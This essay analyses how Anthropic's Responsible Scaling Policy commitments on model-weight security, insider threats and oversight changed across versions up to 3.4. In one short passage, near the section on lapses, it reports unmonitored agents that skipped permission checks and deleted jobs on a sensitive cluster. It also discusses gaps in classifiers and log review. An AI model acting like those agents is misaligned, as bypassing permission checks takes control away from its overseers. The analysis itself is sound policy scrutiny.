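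In the February report, Anthropic concluded that stealing the weights "would be difficult for most attackers", apart from sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. To support this, it listed ten controls and wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with three industry frameworks. The appendix on weight security includes no results from audits or simulated attacks.

The company also considered whether a thief might distribute a stolen model widely. It thought this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do so without Anthropic "becoming aware and taking action to shut it down". Such action might work against a website selling access to the model, but not against files that thousands of people had already downloaded.

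### What version 3.0 kept

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the security it had envisaged for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had done much the same thing at ASL-3 with the May 2025 footnote.

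Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. ASL-3 security is in the first group. Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The old CBRN-3 threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the new threshold omits.

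This commitment is firmer than the old one in one respect. Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but the new promise to maintain ASL-3 has no such exception.

The 2024 rewrite had put the outcome ahead of particular controls. In 2026 Anthropic promised to maintain its controls but did not promise the outcome. It writes in its Roadmap that it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected" but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could honestly guarantee more, but version 2.2 did not require a guarantee, only a judgement by the two officers that the company was highly protected.

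Unchanged controls also protect less as attackers improve. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects attackers' abilities to grow faster than defences. The company also expects stricter customer checks and stronger barriers to distillation to make theft more tempting, since both close off other ways of getting an unguarded model. Better deployment safeguards could therefore make attempts to steal the weights more likely.

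The table compares the parts of the old standard with version 3.4, the newest.

| Part of version 2.2 | Position under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Security controls | Anthropic's own commitment to maintain or improve them |
| "Highly protected" against most attackers | An aim in the Risk Report and a hope in the Roadmap |
| Lists of attackers in and out of scope | Gone from the policy, partly kept in Risk Reports |
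| Definitions of insiders | Gone from the policy, partly kept in Risk Reports |
| Criteria on threat modelling, audits and partners' systems | No equivalent specific to weight security |
| Re-approval within a year | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Stopgaps, pauses and deletion if security falls short | A duty to report noteworthy changes and deviations |
| ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4 | Gone, along with the threshold |

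The change in the last row removes one of the two original reasons for the standard, a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the next comparable threshold much higher. A model reaches it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by contributing to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible". The gap between the old and new thresholds probably has little practical effect for now, because a model good enough to do a junior researcher's job is likely to be capable enough in biology to need ASL-3 anyway.

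The consequences of failure changed too. GovAI points out that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or record and report noteworthy departures. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the old policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing whatever others did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

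The industry recommendation for the same weapons threshold is modest. A developer should make a strong argument that theft would not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". That wording is closer to the old ASL-2 baseline than to ASL-3. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, one above its counterpart to ASL-3, but does not promise to reach it alone.

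The four later revisions adjusted the higher thresholds and the rules for Risk Reports but did not strengthen or weaken the ASL-3 security commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 both repeat the commitment word for word, and the changelog records no change to it in between.

### The attackers in the Risk Report

An appendix to the February Risk Report still includes the list of attackers. Anthropic writes there that ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective, and excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and certain insiders. These exclusions closely follow those in version 2.2.

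Elsewhere in the same report, the company describes the scope differently. Its summary of weight security excludes all attackers "with nation-state backing", which would rule out the untargeted state campaigns that version 2.2 covered. Another passage names criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as attackers in scope but not terrorist organisations, though it introduces the list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. Readers could resolve similar discrepancies in the activation report by checking the policy, but the policy no longer lists the attackers in scope.

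The wording on insiders also became less clear. The Risk Report keeps the phrase "systems that process model weights", which Karnofsky had hoped to clarify. It lists only "insiders" where the policy had "internal employees", which removes Habryka's best textual evidence that a cloud company's staff were not insiders.

Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders also changed. In the May 2025 changelog, it argued that the models' dangers did "not warrant protection" against them. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them and the most capable state attackers required investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons may be true, since Anthropic could have lacked a defence it did not yet need. But the second supports Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic could not have met a stricter rule in 2025. According to ai.rud.is, the company added in August that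 no leading AI developer meets that bar.

### Security goals in the Roadmap

Anthropic's most ambitious security plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. In the main one, "Leveling up across the board", Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of key improvements by 1 July 2027. This target seems to conflict with Anthropic's observation in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link, because a company could meet the target by fixing 16 of 20 weaknesses when an attacker may need only one of the other four.

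In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building more of its own. It also added platform security, as it began to run more software directly on physical servers without a cloud provider's layer. These additions may eventually make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies central to Habryka's argument, though it would then have to guard the buildings itself.

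A second goal was to start research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and revised targets, lists the candidate projects from February 2026. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. Another would have required everyone, including researchers, to work with models through an interface that never exposes the raw weights. If the interface worked, far fewer people could steal a model, so the standard would exclude fewer people from its scope.

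Anthropic chose two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which helps detect tampering but doesn't prevent copying.

Anthropic publicly set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for an inventory of the components needed for the mock-up and a first analysis of costs. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on "Leveling up across the board". It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and begun using some of the controls, and that it planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future".

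Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. The original plan included physical security to match the isolated networks, but the company said it had set that part aside in favour of other work. Its assessment was therefore generous, but Anthropic published the original goal, the delay and the omission, so anyone can reach a harsher judgement. Outsiders had far less information to judge by when it activated the standard in 2025.

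### Lapses and outside checks

The August Risk Report disclosed a failure of the Deployment Standard that is also a warning about security. From the first use of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biological material did not run on traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers. According to ai.rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

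While this was happening, the company published its February report, in which it described two large groups of users exempt from the classifiers and wrote that other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". That number cannot have included the contractors. The two officers had approved a report that was wrong about the company's safeguards, apparently because nobody had noticed the gap. An exemption from two-party control or from the limit on outgoing data could go unnoticed in the same way, especially if it also switched off logging.

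The August report also describes the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped them from skipping permission checks. But its automated log review still did not cover all employees or all activity on such clusters.

Someone outside the company might find such gaps sooner. Version 3.0 requires an external review only when a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report is heavily redacted. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

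Even a full review might not test security well. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in evaluating models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which is different from knowing how to break into a network. Since July 2026 it has allowed different reviewers to review different sections, so it could assign the security appendix to specialists. The separate yearly third-party review still checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

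In July, Anthropic also changed who inside the company receives fully unredacted Risk Reports. It had been sharing them with all staff who have regular clearance, and now it must share them with at least 200 employees. This keeps the details of weak controls from spreading through a growing company, which is sensible because the reports would help a thief. It also means that fewer engineers can compare the description of a control with what they see at work.

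### Whether the old promise was achievable

Karnofsky says the policy had mixed results for information security, because Anthropic built demanding controls but its staff disagreed about which insiders those controls had to stop. He had pushed for the policy's rewrite for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts.

His account complicates Anthropic's official verdict that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" and at reasonable cost. The company activated the standard only after narrowing it to exclude the threat from sophisticated insiders, so its experience shows at most that the narrower version was feasible. Karnofsky thought the stricter version unrealistic, and Habryka's argument implies that Anthropic could not keep even the narrower promise while it ran Claude in ordinary commercial data centres.

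If they are right, Anthropic can at least keep a promise to maintain existing controls. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge its own arguments: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." thezvi concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. That is slightly overstated for ASL-3 security, since the duty to maintain controls rules out some conduct. Anthropic also decided for itself under version 2.2, but the new policy removed most of the text that outsiders could have used to dispute its decision.

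### The rule on employees, from 2023 to 2026

The rule on theft by Anthropic's own staff shows what each rewrite changed.

| Version | What Anthropic undertook | If it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | A programme against insider threats, with multi-party controls | Pause training and lock down the weights |
| 2.0 (2024) | High protection against most insider risk | Use an equally strong stopgap or delete the weights |
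| 2.2 (May 2025) | High protection against staff who have no access and cannot request it | Same |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Maintain or improve existing controls, with no separate promise about employees | Report noteworthy deviations |

If Anthropic had opened a new cluster and, to save time, let 30 engineers copy weights there without a colleague's approval, version 2.0 would have required it to argue that it was still highly protected against theft by those engineers. But the engineers were out of scope under version 2.2, so Anthropic would have had to consider only whether a hacker could use their accounts.

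Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not promise to stop the engineers, but two-party control is one of the ten measures in its Risk Reports. Dropping it without an equally robust replacement would break Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections, and the next report should include any noteworthy change. Anthropic therefore has less freedom to weaken this control on sophisticated insiders than it had under version 2.2.

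How useful this is depends on Anthropic, which decides what counts as equally robust and which deviations are noteworthy. The next report might be six months away, and the company could redact the relevant passage, though it must now disclose the redaction.

Anthropic could also withdraw the commitment in another revision of the policy. Laws are harder for a company to rewrite, but Anthropic describes the new ones in California, New York and the European Union as requiring leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They do not specify ASL-3 security or which employees it must stop.
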